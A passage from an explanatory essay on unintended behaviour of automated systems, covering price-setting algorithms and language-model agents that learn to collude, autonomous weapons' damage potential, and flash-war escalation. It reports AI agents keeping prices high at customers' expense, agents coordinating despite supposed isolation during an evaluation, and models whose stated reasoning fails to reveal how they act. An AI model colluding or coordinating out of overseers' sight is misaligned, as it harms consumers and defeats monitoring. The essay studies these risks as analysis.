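The programs chose at random to begin with, then increasingly picked the price with the highest value. They could not send messages, and nothing in their code mentioned cooperation or punishment. A session ended once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions at each setting. They measured how far profits had moved from competition towards monopoly:

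profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain was between 70 and 90 per cent across a wide range of settings, and 85 per cent in the setting studied most closely. It fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically responded by dropping its price to about 1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the cut lowered the long-run profits of the program that made it. Programs without a memory, which could not respond to a price cut, made only modest gains.

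The punishment is emergent, since it developed only because each program was learning from the other's prices. It is also awkward for competition authorities, who typically look for explicit agreements.

### Collusion or a failure to learn

Some economists accept that such programs charge high prices but doubt that punishment is the reason. A program that updates only the entry it has just used learns nothing about prices it has not tried. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that this can be enough to keep prices high. Suppose every entry starts at zero, and both firms happen to charge a high price throughout the experimental phase. The value of that price rises because it earns a profit, while the value of undercutting stays at zero. When experimentation ends, both programs keep charging the high price, even though either firm could gain by undercutting. The same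 process can also keep prices at the competitive level, so the outcome depends on chance.

The proof shows that this can happen but not that it is common, and it does not fit the 2020 experiment very well. The programs in that experiment tried each entry about 20 times on average through random choices alone, and they did respond to price cuts. In about half of the sessions, each program had found the most profitable reply to the other's strategy. Across all sessions, imperfect replies cost a program only about 0.2 per cent of its profit on average.

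It is less clear whether the result applies outside Q-learning. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a proof that collusion disappears if programs update all their entries together. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which enough random experimentation prevents collusion, and adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. Results with neural networks were already mixed in the review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), which lists one experiment that found no collusion and another in which collusion developed faster than with ordinary Q-learning.

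Slow learning is another problem. At a mid-range setting, the original programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at one price change every five minutes, though prices began to rise much sooner.

Some evidence comes from real markets. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose in two-firm markets when both firms used pricing algorithms. But firms seldom disclose their software, so it is hard to know whether those programs learned to keep prices high or followed rules someone had written.

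### Unfamiliar partners and places

Calvano and colleagues also paired programs that had settled on high prices with partners from different sessions, and switched off random experimentation. The average profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The new partners were the same kind of program and had learned in the same market, but each strategy suited only the partner it had developed with. The programs kept setting prices that had worked before but no longer did.

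Project Maven is the US military's system for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to ARI, its training images came from the American war in Afghanistan, so it was not useful for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. The remedy was to add satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

ARI argues that a trained system in a new environment will give confident wrong answers that its operators cannot recognise at the time. Maven is weak support for this, because its users evidently noticed the errors and had time to respond. Occasional errors would be harder to catch. People may also be bad at predicting which inputs will cause errors. In a demonstration that ARI cites, pieces of tape on a stop sign led an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign, although most drivers would still recognise the stop sign at a glance.

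### An objective met in an unwanted way

UNIDIR quotes a definition of machine-learning accidents that lists a wrongly specified objective first among the causes. When people specify an objective, they usually leave out requirements they take for granted, such as obeying the law and not harming customers.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-4, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text). They told each of two agents in plain English that its top priority was to maximise the user's long-run profit. Each period, an agent received the prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier periods, along with notes it had written. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, or reveal that the competitor was a computer.

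The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of 300 periods each. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. When asked, agents with the first version also said that lower prices sell more, so information alone does not explain the difference. Fish and colleagues found that prices still rose above the competitive level with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. At one price change every five minutes, 300 periods would take 25 hours, so the eight-year objection does not apply here.

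The agents followed their instructions, at the customers' expense. This is a fairly mild example of a misstated objective, since the firms' owners might have been pleased with the result until a regulator intervened. It also overlaps with the problem of interaction, because it took two agents to keep prices up. But it shows how a harmless-sounding instruction can leave out something important, and how a small change of wording can alter the result.

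### Groups of AI agents

Most of these experiments paired a program with a near copy of itself, but real competitors may use different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers, using the open-source language model DeepSeek-R1. Its "patient" agents had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
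|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that had stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

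Differences between the sellers usually weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding competitors eventually lowered prices, but prices were higher with three sellers than with two. As Knight and Leveson found with backup programs, it is hard to know in advance which differences will help.

The way a firm connects a model to the market also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Most standard learning programs ended up near the competitive price. Language-model agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised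 their pricing only every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

When Bichler and colleagues mixed different kinds of agent, some markets never settled. One agent held a high price while the other learned to stay just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price for a short time to win customers back. An auditor who checked only the models and their instructions could miss the cause.

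Agents can also coordinate on things other than price. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which language-model firms selling several goods divided the markets among themselves without communicating directly. Outside simulated markets, the AI evaluation organisation METR (August 2026) reported that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated during an evaluation at OpenAI.

### What inspection can tell an operator

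The Q-learning programs are about as easy to inspect as a trained system can be. Calvano and colleagues could look up what each program would do in all 225 situations, but still found the strategies hard to describe. The strategies varied from session to session and showed no recognisable pattern, apart from punishing price cuts and then returning to high prices. Looking up every situation also soon becomes impractical as firms are added. With four firms there are 15⁴ = 50,625 situations, and each program's table has more than 750,000 entries.

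Nobody can look up a language model's behaviour this way. Keppo and colleagues write that even the most advanced methods for studying a model's internal workings cannot fully explain how it turns inputs into outputs, and that the firms using these models understand them no better than researchers do.

Language models can write out their reasoning, and inspectors can examine that too. To test whether this writing affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set higher prices, so the written plans did affect its pricing. But the researchers also cite evidence that models are unreliable when asked how they would act in different circumstances.

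*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compares the stated reasoning of nine language models with their pricing. The most collusive model's reasoning accurately stated its intention to cooperate but was unreliable about how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning had the most faithful structure still charged more than the competitive price. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the reasoning alone is not enough to prevent collusion.

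An operator can therefore find out what a trained system did, and can often rerun it with one input changed to see whether that input mattered. The system's written reasoning, if it produces any, may offer a clue. Investigators can't do this much with a human manager. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated market. But these methods can't identify every situation in which the system will fail, and they take time that a battery crew may not have.

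### Coping with the unplanned

Fixed rules have the opposite weakness, because they cover only the situations their writers thought of, and neither Amazon bookseller had thought of an absurd price. A trained system may do better when something unexpected happens. The rematched Q-learning programs recovered most of their lost profits in less than a tenth of the time they had first needed to learn.

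Bichler and colleagues found that language models with no special training in pricing earned more than standard learning programs over a limited period, largely because they adapted faster. The advantage mostly disappeared against programs that could calculate what every other price would have earned. When the competitor was a simple rule that always undercut them, the models quickly started raising their own price, which caused the rule to raise its price too.

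Some tasks are impractical to program with explicit rules. ARI wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, but it accepts that trained systems can find hidden vehicles and people on the ground, whereas older systems tracked missiles and jets in an empty sky.

These are good reasons to use trained systems, but the pricing experiments were an easy test of how well such systems adapt. The programs received a profit figure after every choice, and a bad price did little harm. An air defence battery may get no feedback until its missile has hit something.

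## How much harm an autonomous weapon could do before it is corrected

Someone who notices in time that an air defense battery has hit the wrong aircraft can stop it from firing at the next one. Scharre based his case about autonomous weapons on this chance to correct mistakes. He was concerned with unintended engagements, which are attacks on people or objects that the weapon's operators did not mean to attack. These include fratricide, an attack that hits one's own or allied forces. The US Department of Defense definition he used, from a 2012 directive, also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Destroying the intended tank could therefore still be an unintended engagement if the tank was parked in a crowded market.

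### The argument and its arithmetic

Scharre's argument has four premises:

1. A complex weapon will sometimes select a target its operators did not intend, however carefully they test it.
2. The harm it then does depends on the power of each attack, the rate of attack, the ammunition it carries, its reach, and the time until somebody corrects it.
3. If a person must approve each attack, that person can stop the weapon after its first mistake. Without approval, correction takes longer, and may not come until the ammunition has run out.
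4. Identical weapons share their flaws, so many of them may fail in the same way at once.

He concludes that an autonomous weapon could do more harm in a single failure than an otherwise identical weapon that needs approval, even if it fails less often. This harm is the weapon's damage potential. Scharre puts the relationship in words, but its core fits into a simple formula:

wrong attacks = the smaller of (ammunition carried) and (rate of wrong attacks × time to correction)

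The total harm is the result multiplied by the harm each attack does. A weapon that roams over a wide area has a higher rate, because it comes across more things it could mistake for targets.

Suppose an armed drone carries 12 missiles and has a flaw that makes it mistake friendly trucks for enemy ones. It finds and attacks one every two minutes. In semi-autonomous operation, the operator wrongly approves the first attack, sees what the missile hit and refuses the next request two minutes later. In supervised operation, the operator needs ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and stop the drone, which is long enough for five wrong attacks. In fully autonomous operation, the drone is out of contact for eight hours. That is long enough for 240 wrong attacks, but the drone fires its last missile within 24 minutes.

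| | Time to correction | Wrong attacks by one drone | Wrong attacks by 40 drones with the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Semi-autonomous** | 2 minutes | 1 | Up to 40 |
| **Supervised** | 10 minutes | 5 | Up to 200 |
| **Fully autonomous** | 8 hours | 12 | 480 |

The last column assumes that all 40 drones meet friendly trucks at the same time. Its first two figures are upper limits, because the first operator to spot the mistake can warn the others. A warning would not help with the fully autonomous drones, since nobody can reach them.

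The top row depends heavily on the operator. An operator who trusts the drone's identifications for ten minutes will approve five wrong attacks, as many as in supervised operation, and one who never doubts them will approve all 12. Human approval reduces damage potential only when it shortens the time to correction, and Scharre adds that operators must have enough information to make a real decision.

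Limiting an autonomous weapon's ammunition can prevent more harm than regaining control of it sooner. Restoring contact with the fully autonomous drone after one hour instead of eight would not save any trucks, because the drone would already have fired all its missiles. Sending it out with only four missiles would save eight trucks.

The formula gives the harm from one failure but not the number of failures, which depends on exposure, the number of occasions when one could occur. Scharre warns that small probabilities are misleading here. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft it encounters would attack about 200 in two million encounters, a plausible number given the Defense Science Board's estimate for Patriot in 2003. A planner who heard only the probability might consider the weapon safe.

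Scharre's main evidence for the third premise is that people regained control of the Patriot after each shootdown, and the mistakes did not spread. He thinks the false missile track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 was too rare to recur, but that a fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the Tornado mistake on other flights. This is plausible, since Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, though nobody can test it. His account of the F/A-18 is inconsistent. He writes that people were in the loop for both engagements, but also that the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode. If it was, nobody approved that shot, and the damage was limited because people could stop the system afterwards. That is a reason to have people supervise the system as well as approve its shots.

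### Four ways to attack a radar

Scharre compares four weapons to isolate the effect of human control. All four could use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. Two are real. The HARM is a missile that an aircraft launches at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy is a loitering munition, which circles over an area looking for a target and then dives into it and explodes. It can stay up for more than two and a half hours. The other two are hypothetical drones that would search for radars, fire missiles at them and return home. One would send its operator the details of each radar, perhaps with a picture, and wait for approval before firing, while the other would fire without approval.

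Scharre then supposes that the software starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Consequence of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **HARM** | The operator | At most one wrong target, and only if it lies in the missile's narrow view during a short flight |
| **Harpy** | The weapon | At most one wrong target for each Harpy, anywhere in a wide area |
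| **Drone needing approval** | The drone proposes, the operator decides | One wrong target for each mistaken approval |
| **Drone not needing approval** | The drone | One wrong target after another until it has no missiles left |

Scharre says the Harpy has greater damage potential than the HARM even if their warheads are the same size. By the formula, though, each can make only one wrong attack, because it is destroyed when it attacks. The Harpy is more likely to make that attack, since it has over 30 times as long to come across something it might misidentify.

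HARMs and Harpies also differ in how much harm they could do when an operator launches several. Suppose she launches one every ten minutes. Each HARM finishes its flight before she launches the next, so she can stop after the first mistake. But she could have 15 Harpies in the air before the first finished its flight, and Scharre notes that she may not be able to recall them.

The operator of a HARM can consider whether one specific radar stands near homes, while the operator of a Harpy can only judge whether attacking radars somewhere in the area is acceptable. An operator who chooses the target can still choose wrongly, as happened when an F-16 attacked a Patriot radar in 2003.

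The autonomous drone combines the Harpy's freedom to search with a supply of missiles. Scharre suggests that it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours and roam over thousands of miles. He makes a good case that removing human approval increases the potential damage when everything else stays the same. But designers could also change other features, and an autonomous drone with one missile and a small search area could do less harm in a failure than a drone with 12 missiles and an operator who trusts it too readily.

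### When contact is lost

Approval and supervision need a working link to the weapon. Radio works poorly under water, and an enemy will try to jam it wherever it is used. Scharre describes three settings for an uncrewed vehicle that loses contact.

In the fail-safe setting, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. In the fail-dangerous setting, it still attacks only approved targets but may use limited lethal force to defend itself. In the fail-deadly setting, it may also attack new targets it finds for itself.

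Even the fail-safe setting carries some risk. A vehicle on its way to destroy a bridge cannot get information about refugees who start crossing after its commander approves the attack. The fail-dangerous setting adds more risk than it may appear to, because it depends on the vehicle recognising an attack correctly. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado mistakenly believed that they were defending themselves.

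With the fail-deadly setting, an enemy could jam the link to a supervised drone like the one in the illustration and prevent people from stopping it. People can otherwise stop the drone within ten minutes, so jamming would raise the number of wrong attacks in a failure from five to 12. Scharre allows that fail-deadly might sometimes be less risky for a country's own forces, for instance if the alternative is losing the vehicles that protect them.

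He doubts that militaries will often face such a stark choice. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and carry little data, but a request for approval doesn't need much, so a person in an aircraft some distance behind the drones could keep approving their attacks. He also finds it strange to cut the link deliberately to keep hackers out, because malicious software could still get in during maintenance, and then nobody could take back control.

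Scharre sees the clearest need for speed in defence against large numbers of missiles and rockets, which can arrive faster than people can approve each shot. He is less sure of the value of fully autonomous weapons for attack, and is most sceptical about those that would target people. Soldiers on foot move so slowly that a defender loses very little by waiting for a person's approval.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

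The fourth premise implies a contrast with people. Scharre argues that people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to all make exactly the same mistake. But he accepts that one person's mistake can still kill many people.

On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". According to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), early accounts blamed surface-to-air missiles, but the Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible.

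The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who knew of the first findings, said that the pilot had fired three missiles. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026) relays their account that an Iranian drone had recently got through Kuwait's defences and killed six US troops, and that the Kuwaitis were on edge when their radar showed jets flying towards them. Reuters could not independently verify the Journal's story, according to Zougla's Greek news report *Wall Street Journal*.

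Kuwait accepted responsibility, but officials have added little to their explanation since. *The End of 104-0*, an undated 19FortyFive article written later in the war, describes the incident as still under investigation, with reports disagreeing over whether the F/A-18 or ground-based missiles were responsible. On 5 October 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* attributed the losses to friendly fire, citing Central Command's report from March, but did not identify the weapon or explain the mistake.

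If the Journal is right, a person who controlled every shot made three wrong attacks before anybody corrected him. This doesn't contradict Scharre's claim about thousands of people, because the three shots probably came from one mistaken belief. It is more of a problem for his third premise, because a separate human decision before each attack helps only if the person learns something between attacks. The operator in the illustration saw what his first missile had hit, but a pilot who fires at a distant aircraft may still believe it was hostile.

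People also make the same mistakes as each other when they share training, information or fears. The Army had taught its Patriot crews to trust the system, and people across the Gettysburg's watch thought every friendly aircraft had landed. Differences between people therefore protect a large, scattered force better than they protect a single crew. They would also offer little protection if one operator approved attacks for 40 drones, because that operator's mistaken belief would affect the whole fleet, much as a software flaw would.

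### Whether automation could reduce mistaken attacks

The usual safety argument for autonomous weapons begins with how often people make mistakes. A Center for Naval Analyses report to the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the UN (CNA, 2018) found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper shot a farmer in a ditch after a firefight. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties.

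CNA concluded that a person's final decision to fire is a weak safeguard, and that governments were paying too much attention to it. The Center's 2019 account of the F/A-18 shootdown supports the same conclusion, since an operator approved the Patriot system's recommendation without checking it.

CNA's remedy is to settle more of the difficult questions before the moment of firing. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan paid more attention to the risks to civilians when planning operations. For example, it used surveillance to learn what normal civilian life in a place looked like, so that soldiers could recognise what was unusual. The available data suggest that civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions. CNA thinks software could help with this kind of analysis and with estimating the likely harm to civilians. It also recommends comparing how often autonomous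 and other weapons make unintended attacks, and introducing autonomous weapons in easier settings before harder ones.

The Afghan case also shows that correcting people can take a long time. Soldiers in different units misidentified civilians many times over the years, but the force did not begin to change its procedures until the war's eighth year. An engineer who finds a flaw in a weapon's software can, in principle, correct every copy within days.

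Scharre agrees that automation can prevent mistakes, but replies that this does not require removing the person. His example is C-RAM, a US system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its software tracks friendly aircraft and marks the airspace around them as a no-fire zone more precisely than a person can. An operator still checks that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to allow the shot.

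This combination works less well when time is short. Scharre notes that in chess, teams of people and computers had beaten computers playing alone, but that with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. In such cases a person may not prevent the first mistake, but may still have time to prevent the next.

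CNA's figures are also weaker evidence for autonomous weapons than they might seem, because they show that people make mistakes but not that machines would make fewer. They are shares of casualties rather than error rates, so they have the same weakness as Patriot's 18 per cent. CNA considers air defence one of the easier settings because civilians are rare or easy to identify, but the crew of the Vincennes killed 290 civilians in that setting, and most of the fratricides described here occurred there too.

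CNA is nevertheless right that the comparison of error rates is the one that matters, but it is hard to measure. Suppose people hit a wrong target once in every 100 attacks, and each mistake happens separately. Suppose autonomous drones average only one wrong target in every 1,000 attacks, but all their mistakes come from failures like the one in the table, with 480 wrong attacks at once. Such a failure would happen about once in 480,000 attacks. The drones would be ten times safer than people, and a trial of 20,000 attacks would have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a failure.

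But the trial would probably also go well if the drones were no safer than people. They would then have one such failure in every 48,000 attacks, and the chance of seeing none in 20,000 would be about two in three. The military would therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of drone it had bought. It might also reasonably prefer 480 scattered mistakes to 480 in one afternoon, because it would have time to learn from the early ones.

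### The record in late 2026

The best-established autonomous functions in use are defensive. In 2016, Scharre counted at least 30 countries with weapons that can fire at incoming missiles and rockets unless a person stops them. These weapons targeted objects, not people. They protected occupied ships, bases and vehicles, and the people there could disable the weapons by hand if the software stopped responding. The Harpy also existed by then and fits the definition of an autonomous weapon used here, so there was at least one exception to the statement that such weapons generally did not exist.

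Claims about newer weapons are harder to check. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone designed to attack without a link to its operator, against retreating convoys. The panel did not establish that the drone had chosen its own targets. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch of flight after jamming cuts the radio link. If the operator has already picked the target, such a drone is closer to a HARM than to a Harpy. An outsider usually cannot tell from the wreckage whether the operator or the drone picked the target, and a software change may be enough to switch a drone from one mode to the other.

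The war with Iran has not settled the matter either. Nobody appears to have published a count of attacks by autonomous weapons and how many went wrong, so the comparison CNA asked for in 2018 is still not possible. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 US aircraft reportedly lost or damaged, but not what US weapons hit by mistake. Of those aircraft, 49 had no crew, and at least 45 of the 49 were MQ-9 Reapers, which people fly remotely. Task & Purpose reports that US forces also launched one-way attack drones, but that term can cover both weapons that fly to a chosen point and weapons that search for a target.

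Failures in trials are better documented, although they involve control of the vehicle, not the choice of a target. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an uncrewed boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California and another had run into it. In an earlier test, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the vessel towing it, throwing that vessel's captain into the water. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen uncrewed boats had rejected their commands and stopped during a Navy exercise. Their software treated stopping as the safe response, as Waymo's and Baidu's did, but the motionless boats were a hazard to other ships.

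## How opposing automated forces could escalate a conflict by mistake

The boat that suddenly accelerated during the US Navy's trial had only friendly vessels around it. If another country's automated boats had been nearby, their software might have classified the movement as an attack and fired, and the Navy's other boats might then have fired back. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warned that accidents could make conflicts spiral out of control in this way. He called this a flash war, in which opposing automated forces rapidly escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene.

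Nobody has yet reported a flash war, so the argument depends on how such forces would probably behave and on events that resemble part of the process.

### From a false alarm to a battle

One of the fuller accounts comes from a physicist and a political scientist, Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They imagine a severe crisis in which both sides think war may break out and have placed swarms, large groups of cooperating drones, close to each other. The exchange might then go as follows:

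1. Each side programs its swarm to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, because a swarm that waits may not survive to fire. Neither side knows the other's rules.
2. Something produces a false sign of attack. It might be a glint of sunlight that the software takes for a rocket's flame, an unexpected move by the other swarm or a simple malfunction.
3. The first swarm dodges or fires. Even dodging may look like a move into position for an attack.
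4. The second swarm's software detects what may now be a real attack, and fires back under its own rules.
5. The first swarm's software now has good evidence of an attack, so it fires again. Each further response counts as a new provocation.
6. Officers on both sides begin to work out what is happening after their forces have already been fighting for some time.

By the fifth step, discovering that the original threat was only a glint of sunlight no longer helps much, because the missiles that followed it are real.

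Neither side needs aggressive rules for this to happen. Suppose each side programs its forces to answer an attack with 90 per cent of the force it has just faced, so that any exchange should die down. But each side's software also overestimates attacks by 30 per cent, because it counts doubtful radar tracks as missiles to be safe. Each response is then larger than the one before:

0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17

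If one side fires 10 missiles in response to a false alarm, the other answers with about 12, the first with about 14, and the twentieth response is about 230 missiles. At one response every 15 seconds, the exchange reaches that point in five minutes. If each side had only 300 missiles, both would run out in less than four minutes.

With an hour between responses, the same rules would take most of a day to escalate that far, leaving time for someone to telephone the other side. The exchange would also have died down if the software had overestimated attacks by less than about 11 per cent. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether a product is slightly above or below 1. Here neither side can calculate that product in advance, because it depends on the other side's rules and on errors in both sides' sensors. Real forces would not follow a formula this simple, but the example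 shows that two fairly restrained rules can together escalate a conflict.

Altmann and Sauer write that this mechanism does not apply when only one side has swarms.

### What an opponent adds

The faults at Three Mile Island combined by chance, and nobody was trying to make them worse. In a war, an opponent has reasons to hide information, mislead the other side's machines and cut its communications.

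Eisen could work out the booksellers' rules by watching their prices for a few days, but interactions between opposing military systems are hard to study because militaries keep their rules secret and may save some of them for a real war. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could test or train for encounters between these systems beforehand. A military can rehearse against its own guess at the enemy's software, but the pricing programs described earlier did much worse when paired with programs they had not trained with.

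An opponent can also cause the false alarm on purpose. Scharre lists hacking and "enemy behavioral manipulation" among the things that could turn large numbers of autonomous weapons on friendly forces. An enemy who learns what makes a system fire can supply that input without breaking into the software, for instance by sending decoys to use up its missiles. An automatic response to such deception may produce an attack that nobody ordered, where a human commander could have hesitated. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, warns that third parties might also hack the algorithms that watch for missile launches or send them false signals.

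Jamming cuts weapons off from the people who might notice the mistake. It also gives militaries a reason to choose weapons that need no radio link, which nobody can call back. Altmann and Sauer list working without a link among the attractions of autonomy, along with the shorter delay between detecting a target and firing.

Waiting for a person to check a report becomes riskier as the enemy's weapons become faster. The check may still take two minutes, but more can happen in that time. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider. How cautious each side is then depends on how cautious it thinks the other will be, even if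 both would prefer to keep people in control.

### How far the market comparison holds

Altmann and Sauer cite the Amazon textbook and the Flash Crash to show that runaway interactions between programs already happen. But war differs from trading in several ways that affect the comparison.

| | Electronic market | Opposing automated forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Programs respond and complete trades in thousandths of a second | Software may decide as quickly, but drones and missiles take seconds to hours to arrive |
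| **Cost of each action** | Placing or cancelling an order costs almost nothing | Each attack uses up a weapon and may kill people |
| **Physical limits** | Programs can resell the same contract again and again | Ammunition, fuel and range run out |
| **Referee** | An exchange can halt all its traders at once | Nobody has authority over both sides |
| **Cancelling the result** | Exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades after the Flash Crash | Nobody can undo deaths |
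| **Effect of one side stopping** | Prices may fall further, because fewer buyers remain | The exchange slows down, but the side that stops may lose its forces |

Travel time, cost and limited ammunition make a flash war slower and more limited than a flash crash. These constraints are weakest in cyber warfare, where an attack arrives almost instantly and the attacker can often repeat it cheaply. They also restrict cheap drones less than expensive missiles.

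The most serious way in which military conflict is riskier than automated trading is that no one can impose a pause on both sides. The five-second halt in 2010 applied to everyone trading the E-mini because they all used one exchange. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority to enforce shared rules. A country that programs its own forces to pause can't make the enemy's forces do the same.

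A one-sided pause could still help more in war than it did in the market, because a force that stops firing removes what the other side is responding to. But its commanders may fear losing the force while it waits.

People also get far more practice with markets. Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions occur daily, so regulators and firms have many chances to find bad combinations of rules. Opposing automated forces would meet much less often, so there would be fewer occasions for an accident, but also fewer small accidents to learn from before a large one. The market cases are therefore good evidence that sensible rules can combine badly, but they are little help in estimating how often this would happen in war or how far it would go.

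### Whether leaders and slower weapons would break the chain

Horowitz, a political scientist who ran the aircraft-identification survey with Kahn, has written about both sides of this question since before the current language models existed. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* introduces his 2019 article on how autonomous weapons could affect arms races and deterrence. The article focuses on the weapons' greater speed and the reduced human control over them.

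Speed can be dangerous even if every machine works. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, a seminar report, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could let a country win a war faster but also lose it faster. In 2026 he said that leaders who fear losing before they can make a reasoned decision might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's have landed. They might also give commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons. Either choice reduces the margin for error in peacetime, before any drone mistakenly detects an attack.

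But Horowitz also gives reasons for scepticism. Leaders usually avoid limiting their own choices because they want to control whether a conflict escalates. Militaries want weapons that work, and the US military has been slow to adopt AI in critical systems partly because it is hard to show that such systems are safe. Countries with nuclear weapons already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a rapid defeat would not necessarily make deterrence fail. And software that detects a missile launch sooner could give leaders more time to think.

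An exchange of fire need not lead to war. In the illustration, both sides run out of missiles within minutes, and someone then has to decide whether to send more. The United States and Iran did not go to full-scale war after the Vincennes shot down the airliner.

These are strong arguments against a war that machines fight from beginning to end, but they depend on militaries staying cautious under pressure. Patriot is a discouraging example, since crews came to use its automatic mode despite the Army's original guidance. Leaders have also sometimes been willing to automate the gravest decisions. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for use if an attack killed its leadership. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets that broadcast the order to strike.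 Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Horowitz thinks a country's willingness to take risks with automation depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that feels secure has little reason to take these risks, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike has more. This would explain Perimeter fairly well. He adds that the evidence so far is too limited to support even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability.

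Leaders may also step in too late to prevent serious harm. A clash of a few minutes could sink several ships, and leaders would then have to decide how to respond, with their publics angry and no proof that the clash was an accident. The clash might also damage nuclear systems. Altmann and Sauer note that swarms could attack nuclear command systems, antennas and sensors, and Horowitz notes that conventional and nuclear forces sometimes share command systems. A government that lost part of its warning network in a clash of drones might reasonably wonder whether a nuclear strike was coming. A brief automated battle followed by slower human decisions is more plausible than a war that machines run throughout.

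### False alarms of nuclear attack

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was not certain, but he later explained that he would have expected an American attack to begin with more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

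The United States had similar false alarms. On 9 November 1979, data from an exercise got into the live warning computers, and screens showed a large Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Both times, staff checked the displays against radar and satellite data and found no attack.

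Staff had time for these checks because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. The Americans could also consult evidence that did not come from the faulty computer. With that much time and evidence, human approval is a far better safeguard than it was when the crew shot down the Tornado.

The false alarms show that warning systems fail in ways their designers did not expect, but they include only the first step of a flash war. In 1980, American forces moved closer to readiness, but no Soviet system responded by doing the same with Soviet forces. The record would also look much the same whether the danger was small or people were lucky, because if one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to count it.

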